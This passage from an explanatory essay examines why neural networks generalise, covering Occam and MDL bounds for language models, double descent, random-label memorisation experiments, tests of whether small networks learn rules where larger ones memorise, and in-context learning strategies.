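Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count individual tokens instead. This made n so large that L could be large too, so they could use ordinary models with each parameter rounded to about two bits. For the language model LLaMA2, tested on a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound was 4.28 bits per token with 7 billion parameters and 6.39 with 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. These models write good text, but the guarantee is narrower because it covers only what might come next after passages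 already in the data.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether larger models have better bounds, probably because they described the models differently. In the earlier study, four larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 849 million parameters, had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10, slightly better than the smallest version's. In the later one, the largest LLaMA2 had the worst bound. The later study rounded every parameter to two bits, which makes the description ten times longer when the network is ten times larger. The earlier study trained only a short list of values, so the length of the description barely depended on the network's size.

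Model builders usually increase the amount of data along with the number of parameters. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. At that ratio, a model of any size stored at three bits per parameter has a description of about 0.15 bits per training token. For a typical model, they estimate that the gap between training and test error is then at most about 2.6 bits (1.8 nats) per token. The training error is about 2.9 bits per token, compared with about 15.6 for random guessing.

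They then computed the bound for Pythia, a family of language models whose training data are public, with each parameter rounded to four bits. The bound improved as the models grew. Larger models lost less accuracy from the rounding, and their errors varied less from token to token. (The largest, with 12 billion parameters, did not survive the rounding properly, so Finzi and colleagues left it out.)

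A prequential estimate of the information in the same models grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, which would mean that a model with 100 times as many parameters contains about ten times as much information. But the estimate is only a loose upper limit. For a model with a billion parameters, it gives about 19 bits per parameter, although four bits per parameter are enough to store a working copy of the model. The estimate is expected to become the tighter of the two limits only for models with more than 20 or 30 billion parameters.

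### What this means for parameter counts

The Occam bound doesn't include the number of parameters, which matters only because it limits L. A network with P parameters of b bits each takes at most about P × b bits to describe. A small enough network must therefore have a short description and, if it also fits a large training set, must generalise to new cases of the same kind. Mathematics supports this part of the argument for small networks most directly. But a large network, such as the ten-million-parameter wall-follower, can also have a short description.

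An agent's policy must be very small for the bound to give even a weak guarantee from 500 levels. At two bits per parameter, a network with just under 195,000 parameters was too small to hold the game agent's 390,000-bit table for 500 levels. But choices within a level depend on one another, so each level counts as only one independent case. The bound requires about 540,000 levels to guarantee that this network's failure rate on new levels is at most 50 percentage points higher than in training. With 500 levels, the same guarantee requires a policy that fits in about 356 bits.

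Real agents generalise from far less data than the bound requires. The agents that Zhang and colleagues trained on 10,000 layouts did as well on new layouts as on old ones, and it would be surprising if their networks could be described in only a few thousand bits. The bound has to hold for the worst case of model and data, so it guarantees almost nothing about a network slightly too small to hold its table, even if that network generalises well in practice.

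The 2024 study by Lotfi and colleagues offers more direct evidence that models need fewer bits to retain rules than to retain memorised answers. They trained some GPT-2 models on number sequences generated by short formulas, and others on random sequences of the same numbers. As they rounded the trained parameters more coarsely, recall of the random sequences declined much sooner than recall of the structured ones. This fits the idea that a shortage of bits affects memorised answers first. But the rounding came after training, so the result doesn't show that a network with too few bits from the start would have found the formulas.

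### Objections to MDL

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. The 200-bit rule for left-or-right choices might use a command such as "follow the wall". In a language without that command, the description would also have to include a definition of it. If the definition took 1,000 bits, the rule would become shorter than the table after about 1,680 choices instead of 280. Grünwald points out that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, and that MDL risks becoming arbitrary without some principle for choosing the code.

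For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions of the same data differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, however much data there are. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) gives a similar result for two-part codes that can express any computable pattern. With enough data, a fixed difference stops mattering. But it need not be small, and with a few hundred mazes it could easily determine whether the table or the rule has the shorter description.

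The Occam bound holds in any language that is fixed before anyone sees the training data. Otherwise, one could invent a language in which a lookup table of that data has a one-bit name. The choice of language affects whether the guarantee is strong enough to be useful. For a neural network, the closest thing to a language is its design and training method, which make some functions easier to express than others, so a rule that is short in English may not be short for the network.

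Another objection is that no general method can find the shortest description of a set of data. The digits of π, for example, look random, yet a short program generates them. Measured description lengths are therefore upper limits, and a large value may only mean that the researchers compressed the network badly. Trained weights add to the problem because they contain random numbers left over from the start of training, which don't affect performance but still take up space in a compressed file. DeMoss and colleagues removed much of this noise by blurring the weights as far as they could without changing the training error by more than a set amount. Their compressed networks were 30 to 40 times smaller than those produced by simpler methods.

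The most important objection for agents is that the Occam bound assumes training and test cases come from the same distribution, so it does not cover new kinds of cases. In Langosco and colleagues' maze game, the cheese was in the upper right corner during training. "Go to the upper right corner" is a short rule with almost no training error, so the bound would guarantee a low error rate on new mazes with the cheese in that corner, but it does not apply once the cheese moves. "Go to the cheese" would have much the same guarantee, so the bound does not favour the rule that the designers wanted.

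Finally, MDL is a reason to prefer a short description, but it doesn't ensure that training will find one. Elmoznino and colleagues note that no known learning algorithm directly minimises the ideal two-part total, although some network designs and penalties on large weights tend to reduce it. Ordinary training reduces only L(D | H), the error on the training data.

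## Why do networks large enough to memorise their data still generalise?

Statistics textbooks long advised choosing a model of intermediate size, because one with too few parameters misses real patterns and one with too many fits accidents of the training data. Test error plotted against size should therefore form a U, with the best model at the bottom. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with no training error will "typically generalize poorly". The argument for small networks is a version of this advice, with the lookup table on the right-hand side of the U.

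By the mid-2010s, people were going against the advice by training image networks with many more parameters than training pictures until the training error reached zero. The networks still did well on new pictures. An experiment with random labels showed that such networks could memorise their training data.

### True labels and random labels

Two years before the coin-flip experiment on agents, some of the same researchers tried the idea on photographs. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10, then gave every picture a random label and trained the same designs again from scratch. The figures below come from networks trained without weight decay or any other explicit regularisation.

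| Network | Parameters | New pictures right, true labels | Training pictures right, random labels | New pictures right, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain three-layer network | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

With true labels, all three networks classified every training picture correctly. With random labels, they still got all or nearly all of the training pictures right, but did no better on new pictures than guessing, which gets 10 per cent. Fitting the random labels took only a little longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network learned 95.2 per cent of the random labels with no change to the training settings.

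The CIFAR-10 result is less surprising in hindsight. The labels contain 166,000 bits, so the small Inception network had to store only a tenth of a bit per parameter, well below even the lowest estimates of capacity. But the result still shows that the network had enough capacity to store a lookup table of the training labels, and that when trained on the true labels it learned something that generalises much better.

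Parameter counts don't explain the differences between networks either. The plain network has slightly more parameters than Inception and fits the training data just as well, yet it gets barely half of the new pictures right. Inception applies the same small filters across the whole picture, which suits photographs.

Explicit regularisation explains only part of why these networks generalise. Weight decay and randomly cropped copies of the pictures together raised Inception's accuracy on new CIFAR-10 pictures from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. On ImageNet, switching off all the regularisers had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent, but this was still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. Regularisation also did not reliably prevent memorisation. With weight decay switched on, Inception still fitted the random CIFAR-10 labels, although AlexNet did not.

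Zhang, Bengio and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with only some of the labels randomised. The networks fitted every label, including the wrong ones, and their accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. So a network can memorise wrong answers and still use the pattern in the rest, much as the reasoning models in *Reason to Rote* did. Researchers call this benign overfitting when the memorised errors do little harm to predictions on new cases.

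### A second descent

Belkin and colleagues proposed that the U-shaped curve of test error against model size is only the first part of a longer curve, called double descent. As a model grows, its test error falls, then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit the training data exactly. Beyond the threshold, the error falls again, often below its earlier minimum.

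Their clearest case used a network whose first layer computed random features of each picture, with only the weights on those features adjustable. When the network learned from 10,000 handwritten digits, its error on new digits peaked at 10,000 features, where it could not classify them at all. Adding more features then improved it so much that the limiting model, with infinitely many features, beat every finite one.

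Belkin and colleagues also trained ordinary networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. The networks had to reproduce ten output numbers for each digit, or 40,000 in all, and test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters. Random forests, which average many decision trees, gave a similar curve, so the effect also occurs outside neural networks.

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues extended the result to the convolutional networks used for images and to transformers. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, more training data require a larger model to fit them, which moves the peak in test error towards larger models. For some intermediate sizes of a translation model, training on 4.5 times as much data increased test error. The error can also fall, rise and fall again as a single network trains.

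The peak was largest when the researchers had deliberately corrupted some labels. With clean labels it was smaller and "easy to miss".

### Why the smallest model that fits is the worst

An example with two training cases shows the whole curve. The true rule is to add two numbers. The first case has inputs 1 and 1 and the answer 2. The second has inputs 1 and 1.01, with the answer wrongly recorded as 2.11 instead of 2.01. Each model multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and adds the results. After training, it has to predict the answer for 1 and 2, which is 3.

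| Inputs used | Weights | Prediction (truth: 3) |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 2.055 | 2.06 |
| Both | −9 and 11 | 13 |
| Both, plus an irrelevant third | 1.00, 1.00 and 0.10 | 3.0 or 3.1 |

The model with one weight can't fit both cases, so it fits their average. The model with two weights can fit both, but only with one setting of those weights. Because the two cases are nearly identical, an error of 0.1 in one answer makes the weights very large, which makes the prediction very inaccurate.

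The third input is unrelated to the answer, but it happens to be 0 in the first training case and 1 in the second. Many combinations of three weights fit both cases, and the table shows the one with the smallest sum of squares. With these weights, the largest of the three models has learned the true rule almost intact and memorised the recording error in the third weight, where the error does almost no harm.

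I chose that third input to be convenient, but many random inputs have the same effect because they make any two cases look different.

The general case has a formula. Suppose a model has p inputs and n training cases, that the inputs are independent random numbers with variance 1, and that each recorded answer contains random noise with variance s². Training picks the weights that fit best and, where many fit exactly, those with the smallest sum of squares. Fitting the noise then adds this much, on average, to the squared error on new cases:

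- s² × p / (n − p − 1), when p is less than n − 1
- s² × n / (p − n − 1), when p is greater than n + 1

Both come from averaging over the random inputs how far the noise pushes the fitted weights from the true ones. For n = 100:

| Inputs (p) | Error from noise, in units of s² | Share of the true pattern lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50/49 = 1.02 | 0 |
| 95 | 95/4 = 23.75 | 0 |
| 110 | 100/9 = 11.1 | 9% |
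| 1,000 | 100/899 = 0.11 | 90% |

Between 99 and 101 inputs, the average is infinite.

The last column is the bias term. When p exceeds n, the training cases determine the weights in only n of p directions, and the smallest weights that fit the data are zero in all the others. The model therefore misses a fraction 1 − n/p of the true pattern, measured by its squared size. The model with 1,000 inputs avoids the peak by learning almost nothing. If the pattern is as strong as the noise, its total error is 0.11 + 0.90 = 1.01, compared with 1 for a model that always predicts zero.

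This formula explains the peak, but not good performance far to the right of it. One possible explanation is that the inputs that matter vary more than the rest. The smallest weights that fit the data rely mainly on the inputs that vary more, and spread the noise over the many that vary less. Another is that extra inputs add information. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) gets a second descent from a linear model in which every input is a noisy copy of the answer, so a larger model has more copies to combine.

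### Small weights

Training can find the smallest weights that fit a linear model's data without an explicit penalty on large weights. If all weights start at zero, each adjustment adds some multiple of a training case's inputs, so the final weights are a combination of those inputs. Only one such combination fits the training cases exactly, and Zhang, Bengio and colleagues show that it has the smallest sum of squares of any weights that do. This preference for small weights is an inductive bias of the training method.

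A larger model can fit the same data in more ways, so this preference can lead to a smoother fit. Belkin and colleagues fitted a curve through ten points using 40 random features and then 4,000. Both curves passed through every point, but the second was visibly smoother, and a scaled measure of the size of its weights was 159, compared with 695 for the first.

The size of a network's weights may matter more for generalisation than their number. In 1998, before any of these experiments, Peter Bartlett proved a bound on generalisation for networks with sigmoid units, whose output changes smoothly between two limits. The bound depends on the total size of the weights at each unit, however many units there are. A network with many tiny weights can't change its answer sharply between similar inputs, which it would need to do to store arbitrary answers.

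Bartlett's bound doesn't cover the now-common ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged, so the size of individual weights reveals little about what the network computes. Even in linear models, small weights don't reliably indicate good generalisation. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues halved the test error of one digit classifier, from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent, by preprocessing the images, yet the size of its weights rose from 220 to 390. They describe small weights as only "a very small piece" of the explanation.

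### Most settings of the parameters give simple functions

Training may hardly need to prefer simple functions, because they may already take up most of the parameter space it searches. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested this on a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. A function here is a list of 128 answers, one for each combination of inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The network has about 2,000 parameters and can produce almost any of them.

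The researchers set the parameters at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. From the curve they fitted, the most common function appears in about one draw in 89. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never have appeared twice. They estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolated, because they could not measure probabilities much below one in ten billion with ten billion draws. All the common functions were simple, meaning that a compression program could shorten their lists of answers considerably.

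Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, explain why the strength of the bias towards simple functions matters. The number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so there are about a thousand times as many 20-bit functions as 10-bit ones. If each 20-bit function is a thousand times less likely, the two groups are equally likely overall, and the training data can determine which kind the network learns. If the probability instead halves only every two bits, each 20-bit function is 32 times less likely than a 10-bit one, but the 20-bit functions as a group are 32 times more likely, and the imbalance keeps growing with complexity. So a network can favour simple functions quite strongly and still learn complicated ones.

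Researchers tested this by weakening the bias towards simple functions while keeping the number of parameters fixed. In some networks, they could do this by drawing the starting weights from a range eight times as wide. They trained networks with the stronger and weaker bias on 64 of the 128 input combinations until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker bias did much worse when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complicated. Larger starting weights also made generalisation worse on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. Changing the starting weights could affect training in other ways, but the researchers could predict the complexity of the functions that training found using only the bias and how well functions of each complexity fit the data.

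Another of their experiments comes close to testing the case for small networks directly. They capped the complexity of the learned function, rather than the number of parameters, and discarded any solution above the cap. When the cap was below the target's complexity, the learners usually couldn't fit the training data. All of them did best when the cap matched the target's complexity. As the cap rose further, a learner that picked at random among the functions that fitted the data made steadily more mistakes, while the network with the strong bias hardly changed, because it already avoided the complicated solutions the cap was meant to exclude.

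This account doesn't explain why simple functions, in this sense, should suit so many real problems. It also explains little about why some designs generalise much better than others, which Mingard and colleagues treat as a separate question. And it depends on the assumption that training reaches each solution with a probability roughly proportional to the space that solution occupies. Wilson cites some support from experiments that repeatedly set a network's parameters at random until it fit its data. These networks generalised about as well as ones trained in the normal way, which suggests that the training method's bias towards certain solutions is helpful but not essential.

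### A preference instead of a limit

Wilson argues that a learner should be able to represent almost anything and should prefer simple solutions among those that fit the data. He calls this preference a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a restriction, which rules solutions out.

His main example fits a curve to points with a polynomial, a sum of powers of x, each multiplied by a weight. The usual way to avoid fitting noise is to allow only low powers. Wilson allows high ones and makes them expensive:

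loss = error on the data + Σ γ^j × w_j², with γ greater than 1

Here w_j is the weight on the j-th power of x. If γ is 2, the penalty on a given weight is 1,024 times as large for x^10 as for the constant term. The model fits a straight line to points that lie on one, and uses higher powers only when it needs them to fit the data. Wilson compared a second-order polynomial, an ordinary 15th-order one and a 15th-order one with this penalty on three problems of different complexity. The penalised version did at least as well as the others at every amount of data. A 150th-order version could fit pure noise exactly and still gave sensible curves for structured data, so it reproduces the random-label puzzle in a model that is easy to inspect.

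He also describes networks that predict molecules' properties, which stay the same when a molecule is rotated. Networks with a mild preference for that symmetry did as well as networks with it built in, and much better where the symmetry was only approximate.

The Occam bound fits this view because it depends only on the solution that training found. In the polynomial example, Wilson chose a penalty that favoured low powers, which happened to suit the problems. But nobody chose the preference inside a large neural network, and people usually discover by testing whether it suits a given task. A preference for simple rules can also fail, as when Langosco and colleagues' agent found a simple rule that led it to the wrong corner.

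### Can a larger model be simpler?

In 2019, Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, drew a stronger conclusion from double descent. Past the interpolation threshold, every model fits the training data perfectly, so a better fit can't explain why larger models do better on new data. He argued that the improvement must come from the inductive bias, and that if this bias favours simplicity, the larger models have found simpler solutions. His claim set aside the random noise in the weights and applied only to models with no training error.

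Double descent may be rare in practice, because developers often use early stopping, which means they stop training when error on held-out data stops improving. Belkin and colleagues agree that early stopping makes the peak hard to see, and OpenAI's summary reports double descent for training without early stopping or regularisation. A penalty on large weights can also remove the peak. In the two-case example, adding 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights to the training error changes the weights from −9 and 11 to about 1 and 1, and the prediction from 13 to 3. Hubinger accepted the point about early stopping, but thought that double descent still revealed something about why larger models are better.

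A "simple" function can mean a smooth one or one with a short description. Weight decay makes a function smoother but doesn't necessarily shorten its description, while rounding the weights gives a shorter description with no gain in smoothness. Most of the evidence from double descent concerns small weights and smooth functions, but Hubinger was interested in compact policies. Inferring that a model is simpler because it generalises better is also somewhat circular, since the link between simplicity and generalisation is part of what needs explaining.

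Independent measurements give the claim some support. Maddox and colleagues counted the directions in which a small change to a trained network's parameters would noticeably worsen its fit. They summed λ/(λ + α) over all directions, where λ measures how sharply the error rises in that direction and α sets the scale. With α = 1, two directions with λ = 100 and one with λ = 0.01 give a total of 1.99, or about two effective parameters. Among networks that fit their data, larger ones had lower totals. Wilson goes further and says that larger trained models take less memory to store once compressed, but calls the reason an open question. He suggests that as parameters are added, the number of settings that tolerate small changes grows faster than the number that don't.

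Valle Pérez and colleagues, by contrast, expected the bias towards simple functions to change little with the number of parameters, once a network is large enough to express them all. They were describing networks with randomly set parameters, before training, so both findings can be true. Together, they make it reasonable to believe that a larger network often finds a simpler solution to the same data, but not that it always does. The pattern may also fail when the data grow with the model, as they usually do for language models, because there is then more to learn.

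### Which networks have room for the table?

A network with too few parameters cannot hold the table, as stated in step 1 of the argument for small networks. But the image networks were well above that size and still generalised, so limited capacity can't explain why they did.

Double descent also makes the step riskier to act on. A designer who shrinks a network until the table barely fits may choose the worst possible size. In the calculation with 100 cases, cutting the inputs from 1,000 to 110 multiplies the error from noise by 100, and cutting them further to 95 doubles it. A small model helps only when its size is well below the threshold. The peak may be slight if the training answers contain no errors, but any pattern the model is too small to represent also acts like noise.

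A large language model trained in 2025 or 2026 is usually below the threshold, meaning it is too small to memorise all the data from its main training run. Wilson notes that many of these models are not over-parameterised. The model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens had, on a deliberately low estimate, about 500 times more to memorise than it could hold. Companies rarely publish such figures for their largest closed models, so for many systems of 2026 this is inferred from open models. The second descent is mostly irrelevant to such training runs, and larger models improve largely because they can fit more of the data.

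The same model can be heavily over-parameterised later, when developers train it further on a few thousand examples. Image networks trained on small collections are also over-parameterised, and so is the game agent trained on 500 levels, by nearly every estimate of capacity. If agents behave like these image networks, shrinking the game agent until its table barely fits could make it worse on new levels, though shrinking it further might then make it better.

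## Do small networks learn rules where larger ones memorise?

The argument for small networks is easy to test by training one design at several sizes on data that follow a rule, with some cases held back. If the argument holds, the smaller networks should get the held-back cases right and the larger ones should get them wrong, with the switch at about the size where a network can first store a table of the training cases. Several groups have seen something like this switch, but it's much less clear that limited capacity causes it.

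### Four problems held back

The most direct test is in *Too Big to Think*, by Joshua Barron and Devin White. They trained transformers on the 200 additions and subtractions of two single digits, except for 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. They found their smallest network by widening a minimal transformer until it could learn arithmetic, which took 1,460 parameters. The largest had 10.6 million. They also trained each design on 50 statements about capital cities, where there is no rule to find, and then on both tasks together.

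| Parameters (arithmetic version) | Withheld problems solved | Capitals recalled | Withheld problems solved after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% | 0 of 40 |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 |

The first two columns of results look just like the predicted switch. The three larger networks solved every arithmetic problem they had trained on and none of the withheld ones. The 5,260-parameter network solved a couple of withheld additions early in training, but got them wrong after about 5,000 steps. Barron and White also trained the largest network for 1.5 million steps instead of 30,000, and it still solved none of the withheld problems.

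But the "40 of 40" score comes from four problems attempted ten times each, and a network that has learned 7 + 5 will usually get it right on all ten attempts. Two of the four problems have the same answer. The paper gives only one result for each size under each setting, so it doesn't show how often a 1,460-parameter network would succeed from different random starts.

The scoring method also makes a successful result more likely. The researchers tested each network about 120 times, once every 250 steps, and reported its best score. That score included the withheld problems, so they were using those problems to choose which result to report. The smallest network reached a perfect score several times, so this wasn't one lucky test, and the larger networks never reached one in the same number of tests. Still, a designer without the withheld answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

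The largest network was also trained with different regularisation and a learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, a thousand times lower than the others'. In a second set of runs, every network had the same regularisation and the pattern was the same, but the learning rates still differed. The three smaller networks shared all these settings, so the comparison between 1,460 and 5,260 parameters is much fairer than the one with 10.6 million.

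Barron and White concluded that the smallest network had not learned a general procedure. When they tested it on problems with numbers up to 19, it got none of the additions right and 4.75 per cent of the subtractions. The test was hard because the network had never seen a two-digit number in a question, but somebody who knows how to add can add 12 and 15. The network may have learned how answers change from one problem to the next on a ten-by-ten grid, which would be enough to fill a small gap in the grid using the answers around it.

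### Was the smallest network short of room?

Sums of two digits run from 0 to 18 and differences from −9 to 9, so each has 19 possible answers. A table of the 196 training answers takes 196 × log₂ 19, or about 830 bits. The smallest network could hold 2,900 bits at two bits per parameter and 5,300 at 3.6. The table would be too big for it only at half a bit per parameter, the bottom of the published range. So the network probably had room to memorise the answers, in which case something other than limited capacity made it learn a solution that also worked on the withheld problems.

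The results for capital cities complicate this. Fifty names of about five letters, at 4.7 bits a letter, come to roughly 1,200 bits. The smallest network in that experiment had 1,930 parameters (more than the arithmetic network, because its text used more characters). At two bits per parameter it should have stored the names easily, yet it recalled only 8 per cent of them. Perhaps this training stored information poorly, or perhaps capacity estimates from networks dozens of times larger don't apply to one this small. If the network's real capacity was just under 1,200 bits, or about 0.6 bits per parameter, then at the same rate the arithmetic network had room for about 900 bits, hardly more than the table needed. A slightly lower capacity would have ruled the table out. So lack of room could still be the cause, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

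Training on both tasks is a better test of the cause, and the result goes against the argument. The second-smallest network was clearly short of room, because its recall of capitals fell from 100 to 88 per cent and it began to miss arithmetic problems from its training set. Barron and White expected this shortage to push the network towards the rule, since learning to add would have freed some space, but it solved none of the withheld problems. The smallest network got only 31 per cent of additions and 39 per cent of subtractions right. The researchers suggest that pressure to memorise facts suppresses rule learning. However, they had also changed the length of the text passages and the number of passages per step for the joint task, and either change might have contributed.

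### Inferring missing facts

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger set of experiments, with a less extreme range of outcomes, in *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Generalization?*. They trained language models on knowledge graphs, which are lists of facts such as "Princeton University is in the state of New Jersey". Some facts follow from others. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. The researchers left out some of these implied facts and tested the models on 1,000 of them, using multiple-choice questions with ten options. They replaced all names with random identification numbers so that the models couldn't get hints from the words. They call the task implicit reasoning because the model has to answer without writing out any steps.

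On a real knowledge graph with 310,116 facts about 14,505 people, places and other things, error on the training facts fell with every increase in model size. Error on the missing facts fell at first and then rose, so an intermediate size did best on them. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to excessive memorisation in the larger models.

They then generated artificial graphs to find out what determines the best size. Adding facts, things or kinds of relation made the best size larger, while changing the number of rules made no clear difference. This fits poorly with the simple argument that the best network has room only for the rules, because a model also needs facts to apply the rules to. To work out who C's grandfather is, it needs the rule and both facts about fathers, and it can store those facts only in its parameters.

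The researchers found that one measure of a graph's complexity predicts the best size fairly well:

H(G) = N × (log λ + R)

N is the number of things in the graph. The other two terms describe a random walk that follows a link to a related thing at each step. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix recording which things are linked, and it is larger when there are more links to follow. Its logarithm is the most information each step can produce through the choice of the next thing. R is the information in the kind of relation followed. The best model size rose by about 124 parameters for each extra bit of H(G). This linear relationship accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in best size across the artificial graphs, and it closely predicted the best size for the real graph.

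A slope of 124 parameters per bit equals 0.008 bits per parameter, compared with about two for storing facts. In slides from March titled *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang (2026) takes the difference as a sign that reasoning demands far more than memorising does. That may be true, but the storage figure measures the information in the facts, whereas H(G) measures the information produced by a random walk among them, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

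The best models probably had plenty of room to memorise their training facts, so gaining that room is probably not why larger models did worse. In an artificial graph with 10,000 things and 100,000 facts, naming one thing takes 13.3 bits, so a table that completes every fact takes 1.3 million bits. The models saw each fact about 100 times, and Allen-Zhu and Li measured about one bit per parameter with that many repetitions, so 1.3 million parameters should be enough for the table. If a step of the random walk produces five bits (only an illustrative value), H(G) is 50,000 bits and the best size is about 6.2 million parameters, nearly five times what the table needs. The best size would be smaller than the table needs only if a step produced less than about one bit.

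Training length is one possible explanation. The best model size was larger after few training steps, then shrank as training continued and settled after about 4,000 steps. The models also trained without weight decay. By 2026, the researchers had retitled the paper and changed what they measured. As Wang describes the method, they train each model for a long time, stop it at its best point, and report the smallest model that reaches the best score. This supports a claim about how small a model can be and still reach that score. It no longer supports a claim that making the model bigger does harm, because larger models may do equally well if stopped in time.

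On a different reasoning task, models needed more layers. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) compared models that answered logic problems directly with models that wrote out their steps. The models that answered directly caught up only when they had enough layers, and they then kept up on problems with up to twice as many steps as those in training. Adding attention heads, which work side by side within a layer, didn't close the gap. A deduction with several steps may need several layers, in which case a shallow network can't use the rule however strong the pressure to learn it.

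### Learning a task from the prompt

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to learn a new task from examples in its input, without changing its parameters. Memorisation takes another form here, because a model can memorise its training tasks and treat every new input as one of them, instead of learning a method that works for any task of that kind.

Ottlik, Ri and colleagues, in *The Effect of Model Capacity on the Emergence of In-Context Learning*, found the predicted switch when they restricted a transformer's capacity enough. The model stopped using the best method for the particular tasks in its training set and instead used one suited to tasks from outside it. They attribute this to the restricted model's inability to memorise all the training tasks.

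*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the model running out of capacity. One of its tasks uses urns that contain eight types of ball in different proportions. The model is given a series of balls drawn from one urn and has to predict the next. A model that memorises stores the contents of the training urns, works out which urn the draws probably came from, and predicts from its contents. A model that uses a general method counts how often each type has been drawn. If four of the first ten balls were red, it predicts red next with probability (4 + 1) / (10 + 8), or 28 per cent, adding one to the count of each of the eight types to allow for those that haven't come up yet. Memorising gives better predictions than counting on the training urns but can go badly wrong on others, while counting works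 on any urn.

The researchers treat a trained model's predictions as a weighted average of the two methods, and calculate the weights from how well each method fits and how complicated it is:

η = γ × N^(1−α) × (L_count − L_mem) − ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_count^β)

weight on memorising = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

N is the amount of training. L_count and L_mem are the average errors of the two methods on the training tasks, and K_count and K_mem are their description lengths in bits, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each method needs. α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the model's behaviour. If α were 0 and β and γ were 1, η would compare the two-part descriptions from MDL, with error measured in natural units instead of bits.

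Memorising has lower error on the training tasks, so the first term is positive and grows with training. The second term is a fixed penalty for memorising's longer description. Counting therefore has the advantage at first, but memorising overtakes it if training goes on long enough.

How soon this happens depends on the number of training urns, which the researchers call task diversity. With a handful of urns, the list is short and memorising wins almost at once. Each extra urn lengthens the list but leaves the counting method unchanged. A large collection of urns also covers most of the possibilities, so knowing the list barely improves the predictions and the first term grows slowly. Setting η to zero gives the amount of training at which memorising takes over:

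N* = [ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_count^β) / (γ × (L_count − L_mem))]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the penalty would quadruple N*. With enough urns, memorising might never take over in any realistic amount of training.

With only those three numbers fitted to 11 training runs, the formula matched the models' predictions very closely, including under conditions left out of the fitting. In a second task, fitting straight-line relationships, it accounted for 97 per cent of the variation on average.

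When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the layers of their transformers, the models memorised more, and the fitted value of β fell exponentially. Small changes in β have large effects. If memorising takes 10,000 bits and counting takes 1,000, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the extra penalty for memorising by about two-thirds. On this account, a narrow network is less likely to adopt a complicated solution, even one it has room for, which might also explain what happened in the smallest arithmetic network.

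This doesn't quite explain why width matters, because the researchers fitted β separately for each width and the formula could also have fitted the opposite trend. They also consider it a crucial weakness that they assume such a simple relation between a program's length and how hard it is to build inside a transformer.

The result is consistent with the evidence that larger image networks often find simpler solutions. Those networks already fitted their training data perfectly, so a simple solution did not worsen their fit. Here, counting never predicts the training urns as well as the list does. A larger network gets closer to the best available fit, so it memorises.

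Other studies of in-context learning found that small size hurts. In *Learning to grok* (2024), which used modular arithmetic, a four-layer transformer balanced memorising and generalising best. A six-layer transformer leaned heavily towards memorising. A two-layer one could not handle new tasks at all and had trouble combining the examples in its input. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) trained transformers to infer linear functions from examples, then changed the kind of input. Larger models were more accurate after most of these changes and were not clearly worse after any. Training kept drawing new functions, so larger models had no fixed list to memorise. This fits the urn formula, which predicts that larger size does little harm when tasks are very diverse.

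### A tiny network that solves puzzles

The best-known recent success for a small network is the Tiny Recursive Model, which *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced for puzzles such as Sudoku. The network has only two layers, but it runs many times on the same puzzle, keeping a draft answer and a set of working notes. It revises the notes six times and then the draft once, and it runs this cycle three times in each of up to 16 rounds. One round is therefore equivalent to passing through 42 layers.

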